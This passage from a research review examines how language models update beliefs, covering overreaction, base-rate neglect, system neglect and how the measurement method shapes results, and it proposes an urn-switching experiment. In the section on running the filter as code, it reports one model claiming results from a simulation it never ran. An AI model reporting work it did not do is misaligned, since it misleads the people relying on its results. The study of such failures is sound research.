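In a film-rating task from the same study, models had to infer which of four types a viewer belonged to and then predict the viewer's rating of another film. Llama 3B would have had to move 61% of its probability to match the Bayesian beliefs about the viewer's type, and Llama 70B would have had to move 45%. To match the Bayesian predictions of the rating, they would have had to move 28% and 53%, so the larger model did better on the first question and worse on the second. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Bayesian calculation used the full range of ratings that each type gave, while the models were given only averages. Even so, it shows that better inference about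 a hidden cause doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

### Beliefs during a series of experiments

Newer models overreacted in a more realistic task. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search for the best protein, chemical reaction or material. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a small batch of candidates and then saw how well they had performed. Some prompts gave the real names of the ingredients, some gave only their chemical properties, and some disguised the task completely with labels such as makes of car and species of tree.

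The researchers then had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning and estimate the probability the first model gave to each ingredient being in the best candidate. They tested these beliefs first with the Martingale Score of He and colleagues, which is negative if high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise. The second test compares the movement of beliefs (the sum of their squared changes) with the fall in uncertainty. For a Bayesian, the two are equal on average. A chemist who goes from 50% to 90% and back to 50% has moved a long way without becoming more certain, though one such swing may be bad luck.

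Errors in reading the beliefs can make a Bayesian fail both tests. If GPT-5-mini misreads a steady belief of 70% as 80% once, the belief will seem to jump up and fall back. Akke and colleagues simulated a perfect Bayesian, added random reading errors of this kind, and got a Martingale Score of −0.035. Correcting for the errors brought the score to 0.002, close to the true value of zero.

Even with the correction, all five models overreacted with every kind of prompt. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as in the average later round. Akke and colleagues infer that the first results overwrote most of the models' earlier beliefs, which would be neglect of the prior. But the models also overreacted when cars and trees replaced the ingredients, which left them no relevant chemical knowledge to neglect, so they probably gave the new data too much weight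 as well.

The main doubt is whether GPT-5-mini estimated the models' beliefs accurately. Its estimates were clearly overconfident compared with the true results, and Akke and colleagues could not tell whether the overconfidence came from GPT-5-mini or from the models it was reading. If GPT-5-mini exaggerated a model's confidence in whatever had just worked, the correction would not remove that error, because the correction assumes that errors are random and unrelated from one round to the next. The researchers got the same result when they inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose. This helps address the doubt, though a model may also choose an experiment to learn something rather than because it expects success.

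### Weak hands in poker

The clearest sign of base-rate neglect comes from two-player poker. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, collected 1,084 stated beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model. They compared these with two benchmarks, one based only on the cards and one that also accounted for the opponent's actions. The model gave weak hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%.

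Weak hands are common in poker, so the model clearly failed to use their frequency. But it may have been hedging rather than favouring new evidence, since spreading probability over several kinds of hand also gives too little to the most common kind.

The model's updates were three to six times too large on average, but their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06, so the correct update accounted for less than 1% of their variation. Ilanyan and Jain describe the updates as nearly fixed in size. Such updates can be too large on average without being too large every time, as with the fixed steps proposed to explain the urn results.

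Ilanyan and Jain also diagnose belief inertia, because the model's beliefs were closer to the benchmark based only on the cards than to the one that included the opponent's actions. But the difference was only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to at most 1, which is weak support for inertia when the model's estimate for weak hands was so far off. The near-zero correlation is a clearer finding and shows that the model mostly failed to tell strong evidence from weak.

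Older tests with word problems found base-rate neglect more directly. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people did. Such problems state the base rate once and never change it, so they provide little evidence about how a model treats a belief built up from a long series of observations.

Overreaction can also occur without a mistaken belief. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups adjusted their choices to reach a shared target. On average, groups of models corrected by about 139% of their error, and groups of people by 77%. A group can overshoot even if every member reads the feedback correctly, because each may try to correct too much of the shared error.

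### Can the same model cling and overreact?

These results conflict less with the evidence of clinging than they seem to. The coins in *BayesBench* and the chemistry in the optimisation study never changed, while the studies of clinging tested models after a change. The same habit could produce both overreaction and clinging. In the example with readings around 2, the discounted filter moved several times too far after an ordinary reading and much too little after a real jump. An experimenter who tested it only on a stable source would call it overreactive, while one who tested it only just after a jump would say it clung to the old average.

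Forgetting at a fixed rate can't explain the most extreme cases of staying with a losing choice, though. A learner with γ = 0.9 would stop favoring a planet after about seven clear results against it, however long it had paid off before, but DeepSeek-V3.2 switched after only 4% of its losses. The models with fitted discount factors were also much smaller than those that persevered in the planet task, and they had no past choices of their own to stick to. No study here gave the same models both tasks.

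There is some evidence that a single model can update too much in one setting and too little in another. Llama-3.1-70B updated far too much in poker, but in the repeated games in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), its internal beliefs changed by about the right amount in early rounds and too little later. The two studies measured beliefs differently, so the game may not be the only reason for the contrast.

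In one experiment, Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave 16 new flips too much weight when they appeared on a separate line labeled "new observations". When the same flips continued the line that held the first 64, they had no effect on its forecast. Because the evidence was identical, neither a general tendency to cling to earlier evidence nor one to overreact to new evidence can explain both results.

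A model's choices can also differ from its beliefs. In the chemistry study, the models changed their beliefs too much after each batch of results, yet they chose candidates unusually close to those already listed in the prompt. They mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning, but this had little relation to how widely they searched. When Akke and colleagues removed the list of past results and let two of the models learn from the data only through a statistical tool, the models became much more willing to try uncertain candidates. Models that seem to stick to an old pattern may therefore be partly relying too much on whatever the prompt contains, which could also make them overreact when it contains only a few results.

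## Whether models allow for noise and for how often change happens

System neglect is the failure to adjust enough for how noisy the data are and how often their source switches. It could explain why some studies find that language models update too little and others find that they update too much. To detect it, researchers have to vary the noise level and the switch rate and check whether the model's answers change enough in response.

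Suppose a model treats every blue ball as evidence of 3 to 1 for the blue urn. With 90/10 urns, where the correct ratio is 9 to 1, it looks conservative, with a β of 0.5. A model that is conservative, and always takes the square root of the correct ratio, would give the same answers. Telling them apart requires a second pair of urns with different proportions. With 60/40 urns, where the correct ratio is 1.5 to 1, the conservative model treats a blue ball as evidence of about 1.2 to 1 and still underreacts, while the first model still treats it as 3 to 1 and overreacts. Similarly, a model that always assumes a switch rate of 0.05 looks perfect if the experiment happens to use that rate.

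A study with one noise level and one switch rate can therefore show underreaction or overreaction, but not system neglect. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), after a series of numbers switched to a new level, Llama-3.2's forecasts settled on that level much faster than those of an ideal observer. But this observer kept a running average of all the data, which suits a source that never changes. The result shows that the model discounted old data, but not whether it discounted too much. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) tests how a model's answers change when the conditions change, and does not count a good fit in one fixed condition as evidence of Bayesian behaviour.

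Most of the experiments on switching sources share this limitation, including those with coins, dice and planets.

### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have given language models the two-urn switching task. None seems to have tested models at every combination of several noise levels and several switch rates while recording the model's belief about the source after each observation.

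Dai and colleagues come closest in design, since their hidden Markov settings varied both how quickly the hidden state changed and how noisy the symbols were. But they measured prediction accuracy, which falls whether a model forgets too quickly or too slowly. Researchers could learn more from such data by fitting an effective switch rate and noise level to the models' predictions in each setting.

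The closest test of system neglect is a forecasting task. In a 2011 experiment by Kremer and colleagues, people predicted the next day's demand for a product from past demand. Some surprises in demand were temporary and others permanent, and the mix differed between a stable environment and an unstable one. A smoothing factor measures how much of the latest error a forecaster carries into the next forecast. It should be 0 if every surprise is temporary and close to 1 if nearly all are permanent.

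*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated the task with 11 models, none using reasoning. The table shows the four for which it reports smoothing factors.

| Forecaster | Stable | Unstable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Llama 70B | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
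| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

All 11 models overreacted in the stable environment and underreacted in the unstable one, as system neglect predicts. However, this test is easy to pass, because the correct values lie near the two ends of the scale. Any factor between them counts as overreaction in the stable environment and underreaction in the unstable one, so even a model that always used 0.3 would pass.

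The differences are more informative. The four models adjusted to the environment by only 0.11 to 0.35, when the correct adjustment was 0.94. The study can't show whether they misjudged the noise or the rate of change, because it used two environments and the correct factor depends only on the balance between noise and rate of change. The models are old, so the results may not apply to current ones.

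Other forecasting studies vary how long the effect of a random shock lasts. In an autoregressive series, each value's distance from the average is a fraction ρ of the previous value's distance, plus a new shock. If ρ is 0, the latest value doesn't help predict the next one, and if ρ is 1, each shock shifts the series permanently.

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) found that a language model overreacted at all six levels of persistence (ρ) tested, and most when ρ was 0. When the model raised a forecast by 10, the new forecast was on average about 4.6 too high with ρ at 0 and 2.6 too high with ρ at 1. The model may adjust too little for persistence, but random error could also produce much of this pattern. Suppose a forecaster knows that ρ is 0, but each answer misses the correct one by a random amount. Every revision is then pure error, and a forecast raised by 10 will on average be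 5 too high. At higher values of ρ, some revisions are justified, so the apparent overreaction shrinks.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave six models charts of similar series. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash forecast as if ρ were higher than it was. The larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the true value, which is evidence against neglect in those models. In one version of the task, the prompt described the type of process and gave the range of ρ as 0 to 1, but not its value, so the models still had to infer how long shocks lasted. Neither of these studies used a source that switches between regimes.

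Urn tasks for language models, by contrast, don't test whether models allow for change. *CogBench* (2024) states the contents of the urns and the prior in the prompt and varies both, but it never switches the urn.

### Noise, exceptions, change and new structure

When a prediction fails, the cause may be something other than noise or a switch. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, ask when a learner should start to consider a kind of rule that it has so far left out. Their learner sees positions numbered from 1 to 16, each with a label of 0 or 1, and tries to predict the next label. Every label has an 8% chance of being flipped. Each episode lasts 40 steps and is one of four kinds:

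- Noise (40% of episodes): the label is 1 from some threshold position upwards and 0 below it, so only the random flips break the pattern.
- Exception (20%): a threshold rule holds except at one or two positions, where the label is reversed.
- Change (15%): the threshold moves once, somewhere between steps 10 and 30.
- New structure (25%): the label is 1 only inside an interval, and returns to 0 above its upper end.

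An interval that ends at position 14 looks like a threshold rule with exceptions at 15 and 16. Li and colleagues generate episodes in groups of four, one of each kind, with the same order of positions and the same random flips, so that the failures are comparable.

The learner starts with a predictor that covers only threshold rules, including ones that move. It can keep this predictor or wait for the next label before deciding. It can also "patch" a position by keeping a separate record for it, or "expand" to a predictor that covers all four kinds of episode, but either action incurs a penalty. Its score is the sum of the log probabilities it gave to the correct labels, minus any penalties.

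The hidden state of an episode can take 7,352 values, few enough for a computer to calculate the exact posterior after any history. The optimal policy uses this posterior to work out the expected score from each action, subtracts its price and picks the best. In a simplified version, expanding now is better than never expanding if

p > (c/H + δ) / (Δ + δ)

Here p is the probability that the new structure is present, c is the one-time loss from expanding, and H is the number of rounds left. Δ is the loss per round from not expanding when the structure is present, and δ is the loss per round from expanding when it isn't. For example, if Δ is 0.5, δ is 0.05 and c is 4, the learner should expand once p passes 0.33 with 30 rounds left, or 0.82 with 10 rounds left. With 5 rounds left, it should not expand even if p is 1.

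The best action can therefore depend on the next position as well as the history. In one example, a threshold at 4 fits every observation except two labels at position 15, and position 16 has not come up yet. The posterior probability is 0.71 for an interval rule and 0.21 for an exception. With a price of 4 and 30 rounds left, the learner should expand if the next position is 2, where both explanations predict the same label. If the next position is 16, where they disagree, it should wait for the label.

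Li and colleagues compute this single decision from the exact posterior. For full episodes, they use an approximation that looks two steps ahead. In shorter episodes, where they could also calculate the true optimum, the approximation scored at most 0.015 points per episode below it.

The noise level and the frequency of each kind of episode never varied, so this is not a test of system neglect in the original sense. But like the switch rate and diagnosticity, the price and the number of rounds left are background numbers that should change how a learner responds to the same observations. They should affect only what the learner does, while the switch rate and diagnosticity should also affect what it believes.

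### What small networks learned and language models did not

Small transformers trained in this environment learned to expand at nearly the right times, scoring 0.04 to 0.09 points per episode below the reference policy. A simple trigger that expands whenever the evidence crosses a fixed threshold scored 1.19 points below it. When Li and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each combination of price and episode length, the trigger still scored 0.42 points below the reference policy.

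The networks also gave the price and the rounds left about the right weight relative to the expected gain. Where 1 is the correct weight, theirs were 0.91 to 0.96 for price and 0.95 to 1.07 for rounds left. One network learned from the score alone, without seeing any correct actions. It did less well at patching: it patched without expanding in 9% of exception episodes, compared with 41% for the reference policy. Still, the results show that a transformer can learn to respond to background numbers if its training rewards this.

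Li and colleagues tested the pretrained language models on a single decision after a fixed history. They used 13 versions from different stages of training, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo 3 Instruct, OLMo 3 Think and Tülu 3 families. The prompt always gave the prices, the rounds left and the next position, and the models had to answer without reasoning.

The models' decisions hardly depended on the history. For OLMo 3 Instruct, the probability of expanding differed by at most 0.01 between the four kinds of episode. Adding a description of the failures to the prompt made no difference. In another test, the prompt described the whole process, including how often each kind of episode occurred. Most models became more likely to expand, but none became more likely to expand after a history from an interval rule than after one from a matching threshold rule. The models therefore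 failed even when they were given the base rates.

When Li and colleagues asked the models to predict the next label instead of making a decision, the failures did affect the answers. At the points where the reference policy expands, their predictions had moved towards the interval rule in 53% to 65% of cases. On the same histories, ten of the 13 models never chose to expand, and the decisions of the other three did not follow their predictions.

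Percentages so close to half are weak evidence on their own, since random movement would go the right way about half the time. Specially designed pairs of histories give better evidence. Both histories in a pair fit the threshold rules equally well, but an interval rule can explain the odd labels in only one. With three odd positions, the models' predictions differed between the two histories by only 9% to 43% as much as a Bayesian's would.

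A poor prior cannot explain this weak response. Even a Bayesian who initially gave interval rules a probability of 0.5% would show more than 80% of the full difference. This counts against the view that these models update correctly but start from bad assumptions.

The language models also revised predictions for the wrong positions. If the true interval runs from 6 to 9, a Bayesian who considers intervals will revise predictions for positions above 9 but not for those well below it. The language models revised both, apparently treating the new structure as a shift in the old threshold rather than a new kind of rule. How surprising the latest label was also affected their predictions more than it affected those of any Bayesian with a wrong prior.

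### What reasoning changed

In a further test, Li and colleagues stated the expected gain per round from expanding, so the models only had to decide whether expanding was worth the price. Without reasoning, 11 of the 13 models became more likely to expand as the gain rose, but the price and the number of rounds left had little effect on their choices. On the scale where the correct weight is 1, their weights ranged from −0.28 to 0.22 for price and from −0.29 to 0.13 for rounds left. The other two models expanded almost every time.

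These 11 models behaved like the fixed trigger. Early theories of how people detect change assumed similar fixed thresholds. Massey and Wu rejected those theories as too extreme because people do adjust to the environment, though not enough.

Reasoning largely fixed the problem when the prompt stated the gain. Li and colleagues let Qwen 3 8B reason until it finished, and let two OLMo 3 Think models reason for up to 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words).

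| Weight relative to the stated gain | Price | Rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| OLMo 3 Think models | 0.99 and 0.85 | 0.97 and 0.74 |

Reasoning did not enable any model to estimate the gain from the history. Only Qwen finished reasoning within the limit when it had to estimate the gain. With reasoning, Qwen became more likely to patch or wait, but it was at most 6 percentage points more likely to expand after an interval rule than after the matching threshold rule. Its decisions also did not follow the price.

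The evidence that models fail to estimate the gain when they reason thus comes from one small model. A 32-billion-parameter model that answered without reasoning also did not adjust its decisions to the kind of episode, though it gave some weight to the price once the prompt stated the gain. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these and might do much better.

### A design that would decide the matter

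A decisive test could give language models the task that Massey and Wu gave people. It would use every combination of their three noise levels and four switch rates, and after every ball it would ask the model how likely it is that the source has switched. In one condition, the prompt would state the urns' contents and the switch rate. In the other, the model would have to infer both from earlier series from the same source, each marked with when it switched.

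The analysis would fit α, the sensitivity to the switch rate, and β, the sensitivity to diagnosticity, in each of the twelve conditions. For example, suppose that with 90/10 urns and a switch rate of 0.20, a model gives a probability of 0.10 before the first ball and 0.25 after a blue one. The first answer is half the true rate, so α is 0.5. The blue ball raised the model's odds from 1:9 to 1:3, multiplying them by 3 instead of 9. Since 3 is the square root of 9, β is also 0.5. In practice, researchers would estimate both values from many answers.

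The table shows what four accounts predict when the prompt states the parameters. How the numbers change along each row matters more than their exact values, which are illustrative.

| Account | α at q = 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | β at d = 1.5, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Uniform conservatism | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| System neglect | 1.6, 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 | 1.9, 1.0, 0.75 |
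| Forgetting at a fixed rate | 2.5, 1.0, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 1, 1 |

If models update correctly but start from poor priors, their estimates should match the Bayesian row, because the prompt supplies the correct assumptions. If they stick to old patterns in every environment, their estimates should match the row for uniform conservatism. The row for system neglect assumes that a model responds to only half of the true variation in each parameter, measured on a logarithmic scale, which happens to give values close to the human estimates. The last row shows the discounted filter, one version of the view that models overweight recent evidence. It assumes that a model acts as if the switch rate were always 0.05 but weighs the evidence from each ball correctly.

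In Massey and Wu's task, the possibility of a switch always pushes the belief towards the blue urn, whereas forgetting pulls it towards 50%. A fixed rate of forgetting would therefore fit their model poorly and could also distort the estimate of β. A second version of the task, in which the source can switch back, would test the last prediction more fairly.

The analysis should also allow older balls to count for less, since neither α nor β measures how much a model neglects the belief it formed from earlier balls. Massey and Wu tested this with people and found some discounting, but too little to improve the fit significantly. They limited their main prediction to blue balls because underreaction to red balls should be strongest where the source is unstable and the signals are noisy. Separate estimates for the two colours would show whether a model underreacts only to evidence that contradicts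 its current belief.

Some controls are easier with language models than with people. Researchers can show a model the same balls in all twelve conditions, so that only the stated numbers differ. One explanation for the human results is that people pull their answers towards the average of the conditions they have seen. Researchers can prevent this in a model by starting a new conversation for each series.

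### Neglect or uncertainty about the parameters

A Bayesian who doesn't know the switch rate can appear to show system neglect. Suppose the observer starts by expecting a rate of 0.05, with as much confidence as if there had been one switch in 20 opportunities, and then watches 50 more opportunities. If the true rate is 0.02, the observer will typically see one more switch and estimate the rate as 2/70, or 0.029. If the true rate is 0.20, the observer will typically see ten more and estimate it as 11/70, or 0.157. The corresponding values of α are about 1.4 and 0.8. They fall as the switch rate rises, which is the pattern of system neglect, but the observer has made no mistake. The same thing happens with diagnosticity if the observer is unsure what the urns contain, for the reason Augenblick and colleagues gave.

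More data would reveal the difference, because after 500 opportunities the same observer would typically estimate the two rates at 0.021 and 0.194, and both values of α would be close to 1. The arm with hidden parameters should therefore vary how many earlier series the model sees. If the slope shrinks as fast as it would for a Bayesian, uncertainty is the better explanation. If the slope persists, the model is failing to learn the parameters or to use them.

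The arm with stated parameters separates the two explanations more directly, because an observer who knows q and d has no reason to shrink them towards anything. If α and β still fall in this arm, that would be evidence of neglect, as long as the model accepts the stated values. Researchers could check this by asking for the probability of a switch before any ball appears, and for the probability of a blue ball from an urn they identify. If a model answers both correctly but its later answers still vary too little between conditions, it is combining the parameters with the evidence incorrectly.

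A model's prior can easily be mistaken for a bias. After further training without any interval rules, one of Li and colleagues' small networks recognised such a rule no later than a Bayesian with the very low prior that this training had taught it. But it was seven steps later than a Bayesian with the original prior, so that comparison alone would make it seem to cling to its earlier hypothesis.

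However, a good result when the prompt states the parameters would not settle how models treat ordinary data. In *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which used two cages of balls and no switching, almost all the GPT-4 and GPT-4o runs explicitly calculated the posterior or the posterior odds. A current model might do the same with the switching urns and score 1 in every condition, because the prompt makes the task a probability exercise.

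The same model could still fail when it has to estimate the parameters itself. Similarly, in the expansion task, Qwen 3 8B could weigh a gain stated in the prompt but could not estimate one from the history.

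## Whether the answer depends on how belief is measured, and on reasoning or training

In Li and colleagues' expansion task, the odd labels affected the models' predictions but not their decisions. Someone who saw only the decisions would have thought the models had missed the new pattern, even though their predictions suggested they had noticed it. Whether a model looks Bayesian can therefore depend on how researchers measure its beliefs.

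### Three ways to read a belief

Researchers can measure a model's beliefs by recording the probability it gives to each possible next word, asking it to state a number, or having it make a choice and inferring which beliefs would justify it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), for example, records stated beliefs and actions separately and counts a change in either as a shift in belief.

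A simple investment problem shows how these readings can conflict. A stock is equally likely to be good or bad. A good stock gains $10 three times out of four and otherwise loses $10, while a bad stock does the reverse. A bond always pays $3. After the stock has gained $10 once, the probability that it is good is 75%. If p is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars, so it beats the bond only when p is above 80%. At 75%, its expected payoff is $2.50, so an investor who wants the highest average payoff should take the bond.

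Suppose a model gives these answers after that single gain:

| Question | What the researcher records | Answer | How the model looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that the stock is good? | Stated number | 75% | Bayesian |
| Is the stock good or bad? Answer in one word. | Next-word probability | 97% on "good" | Overreacting |
| Do you want the stock or the bond? | Choice | Stock | Overreacting |

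All three answers are compatible with a belief of 75%. As with the one-letter forecasts in *BayesBench*, a model can write "good" almost every time without being almost certain that the answer is true. The model may also choose the stock because of a preference for risk.

Choices can hide changes in belief too. After five gains in a row, the probability that the stock is good is 99.6%. Three losses then lower it to 90%. That is still above 80%, so a Bayesian would keep choosing the stock throughout and would seem to have ignored all three losses.

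Even the probabilities that models state depend on whether the questions share a conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers obeyed the basic rules of probability. For example, a film cannot be more likely to score at least 95% with critics than to score at least 90%. When each question had its own conversation, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B's in one of 30.

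### When beliefs and choices diverge

The investment problem comes from an experiment in Zheng's *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (2026). Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, each played 100 blocks of six rounds. The stock was either good or bad for the whole block. In each round, the model looked at an image, such as a crying basketball player, and described the memories the image brought to mind. The model then chose the stock or the bond, saw the stock's result and stated the probability that the stock was good. The instructions said that the images had nothing to do with the investment.

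Zheng sorted the images into ten groups, from the most negative to the most positive. Each step up raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points, or about 15 points from the lowest group to the highest. (Zheng reports 16.8 points, which counts ten steps instead of nine.) The images had almost no effect on the stated probabilities, which stayed close to the Bayesian answer.

Part of this contrast may come from timing, because the choice came sooner after the image than the probability question did. When Zheng asked for the probability directly after the image, the images also had a small but statistically significant effect on the stated probabilities. Even without images, the models chose the stock more often than their stated probabilities justified. A taste for risk could explain this, but not why an irrelevant image changed the choice. Both problems were smaller in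 the GPT-5 models.

In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the probabilities a model states are the beliefs behind its decisions. Their test allows for any consistent attitude to risk. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients. In one conversation they asked for the probability of a disease, and in another they asked for a diagnosis, which the model could decline to make. Suppose a model gives each patient in a large group a 30% probability of having the disease. If that number is the belief behind its diagnoses, it should diagnose the disease equally often in those who have it and those who don't. If it diagnoses the ill patients more often, its decisions must draw on information that the number leaves out.

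Yamin and colleagues tested four model settings, including GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations failed the strict version of the test, but the size of the failure varied widely. Knowing whether the patient was really ill improved predictions of the model's decision by anywhere from nothing to 23%. Random error could account for some of this, since the stated probabilities typically varied by about 10 percentage points when the researchers repeated a question. They conclude that stated probabilities are often a useful guide to a model's decisions, but that users should check this for each model and task.

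Researchers can also estimate a model's beliefs from its internal states. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* does this with probes, simple statistical models trained to predict a hidden fact, such as an opponent's strategy, from those states. The study tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game. The probes' predictions were more accurate than the models' stated beliefs in four of five comparisons.

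Both kinds of belief became less coherent as the games went on. Imran and colleagues measured this with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, the correlation between actual and correct updates. For internal beliefs, the coefficient fell below half its initial value by round 10 of a simple repeated game, and by the third turn in poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. The updates also shrank.

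The opponent's strategy was fixed, and the correct updates in this comparison assume that it was. But the study's standard prompt for the repeated game included the statement that players may adapt their strategies. An observer who allows for change has a ceiling on its log odds, so once it is fairly sure, further confirmation moves it less. Suppose an opponent chooses the first of two actions either 80% or 20% of the time, and the observer allows for a switch rate of 0.05. The slope relating the observer's updates to those that assume a fixed strategy would fall from 1 to about 0.64, and the correlation from 1 to about 0.7. Allowing for change could therefore explain part of the shrinking updates, but not a coefficient that falls by more than half.

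The study also finds a gap between beliefs and actions. In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more by playing the best response to the opponent's strategy as read by the probe. An equally simple predictor that used only the prompt did nearly as well as the probe at this task, because the opponent's past actions largely reveal a fixed strategy. The probe result therefore doesn't prove that the model knew the strategy and failed to act on it. The models' stated beliefs are better evidence of a gap, since acting on them would also have improved their play.

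### Reasoning and instructions

Reasoning greatly improves stated beliefs when the prompt supplies the probabilities. In Filbry and colleagues' protein task, models that answered without reasoning ended up assigning the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian. Reasoning helps less when a model must estimate the inputs itself. Qwen 3 8B, for example, failed to estimate the gain from expanding.

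Telling a model to use Bayes' rule is less reliable. In Yamin and colleagues' medical tasks, an instruction to reason as a Bayesian typically moved the stated probability by about 19 percentage points, compared with 12 for a sentence about how the answer would be scored. These figures don't measure whether the answers became more accurate.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the instruction on a sequence of evidence. A language model acted as the court in criminal trials taken from the records of London's Old Bailey. It read the evidence in three instalments, starting with either the most or the least damaging items. A defendant's guilt does not change during the trial, so a Bayesian who has read everything should reach the same verdict in either order.

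The models, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5, convicted more often when the damaging evidence came first. Cheng and colleagues report that this order effect persisted when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule. Only the verdicts after the third instalment can be used to test for the order effect, because before then the court has seen different evidence in each order.

A switching task would need a different standard, because a model that gave the same answer to both orders would usually be wrong there.

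### Training on better beliefs

Training can change how a model updates, without help from the prompt. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which show how uncertain to be at each stage. According to *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, the benefits appeared to extend beyond the training task.

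But imitation also copies the teacher's assumptions. A model that perfectly imitated a teacher who assumes a fixed source would adapt to a switch as slowly as the Bayesian who sets q to zero. Testing the model on other tasks with fixed answers would not reveal the problem.

Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train three small models to follow a given updating rule. The rules included Bayes' rule and several biased alternatives. On parameter values outside the training range, this reduced the average error in beliefs by 26.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error fell from about 24 percentage points to 18.

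In another version, Cheng and colleagues trained the models on a single family of rules that raise the prior odds to one power and the likelihood ratio to another. The skill transferred best to Bayes' rule and worst to motivated reasoning, in which the court resists evidence against what it already believes. The success with Bayes' rule is weak evidence of transfer because the rule sets both powers to 1, the middle of the 0.5 to 1.5 range used for each power in training.

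*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the BeliefTrack benchmark to test whether models can track which hypotheses still fit the evidence. The models try to discover a rule or find a fault in a circuit over several turns. They can fail by changing a belief they should have kept, keeping one they should have changed, or letting irrelevant information affect their answer. Prompts that told the models to track their beliefs helped only a little, while reinforcement learning with a reward for correct beliefs cut failures by 70.9% on average. Directly adjusting the models' internal states cut failures by 46.1%.

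This is a large improvement, but on a narrower skill than tracking a switching source. In the benchmark, a hypothesis either fits the evidence or doesn't, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model moves its probability by the right amount after a noisy observation. Ruling out hypotheses for good also works only if the truth is fixed, because a hypothesis that failed earlier may be correct after the source switches.

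Training can also make a model act on its beliefs without making the beliefs more accurate. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search for a hidden answer, for example by lifting cups to find an object. Before each action, the agent listed the answers it still considered possible. On turns when the evidence was insufficient and the list still had several answers, untrained agents committed to a single answer 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

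Sin and colleagues then rewarded each action according to the exact posterior, which their simulator could calculate, so a lucky guess earned no extra credit. After training, the agents committed on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns, and their results improved in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but their lists did not become consistently more accurate. The agents did better because they waited for more evidence. Waiting would not be enough if the evidence they had already collected could go out of date.

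### Letting the model run the filter as code

A model that can run code doesn't need to do the arithmetic itself. The two-step update for the urns takes a few lines, and Adams and MacKay's filter is not much longer. The model would have to describe the source, and the program would then apply the same rule to every observation.

The closest test is a harder version of Filbry and colleagues' protein task, one with no exact formula for the answer. Without code, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and recognised that it needed a simulation, but then either used rough approximations or reported the results of a simulation it had not run. With Python, it wrote and ran the simulation, and identified the protein as well as the ideal Bayesian did.

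A program can also keep new evidence from overriding the prior. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which presents a system for automated scientific discovery, describes a language model that held a strong prior belief and then read experimental results. When the model combined the two itself, its belief fell to 0.51, as if it had no prior. When the researchers obtained the prior and the reading of the evidence separately and combined them with a formula, the result was 0.74.

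The hidden protein class stayed fixed during each run, and the prompt supplied every probability the program needed. With real data whose source might switch, the model would have to supply the switch rate, and even a perfect program would give misleading results if that rate were badly wrong. The program could try to estimate the rate from the data, but a short record provides little evidence about it. Even 24 months of sales known to contain no switch would favour a monthly switch rate of 0.02 over 0.05 by only about 2 to 1.

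### Why a heuristic can beat exact updating

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for language models to incorporate evidence into their beliefs. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to use a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' assumptions about the world are wrong, in which case calculating exactly from them can make the answer worse.

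For example, suppose a model assumes that every ball comes from the same 90/10 urn, when the source can switch in either direction at a rate of 0.05. The model sees ten red balls followed by three blue ones.

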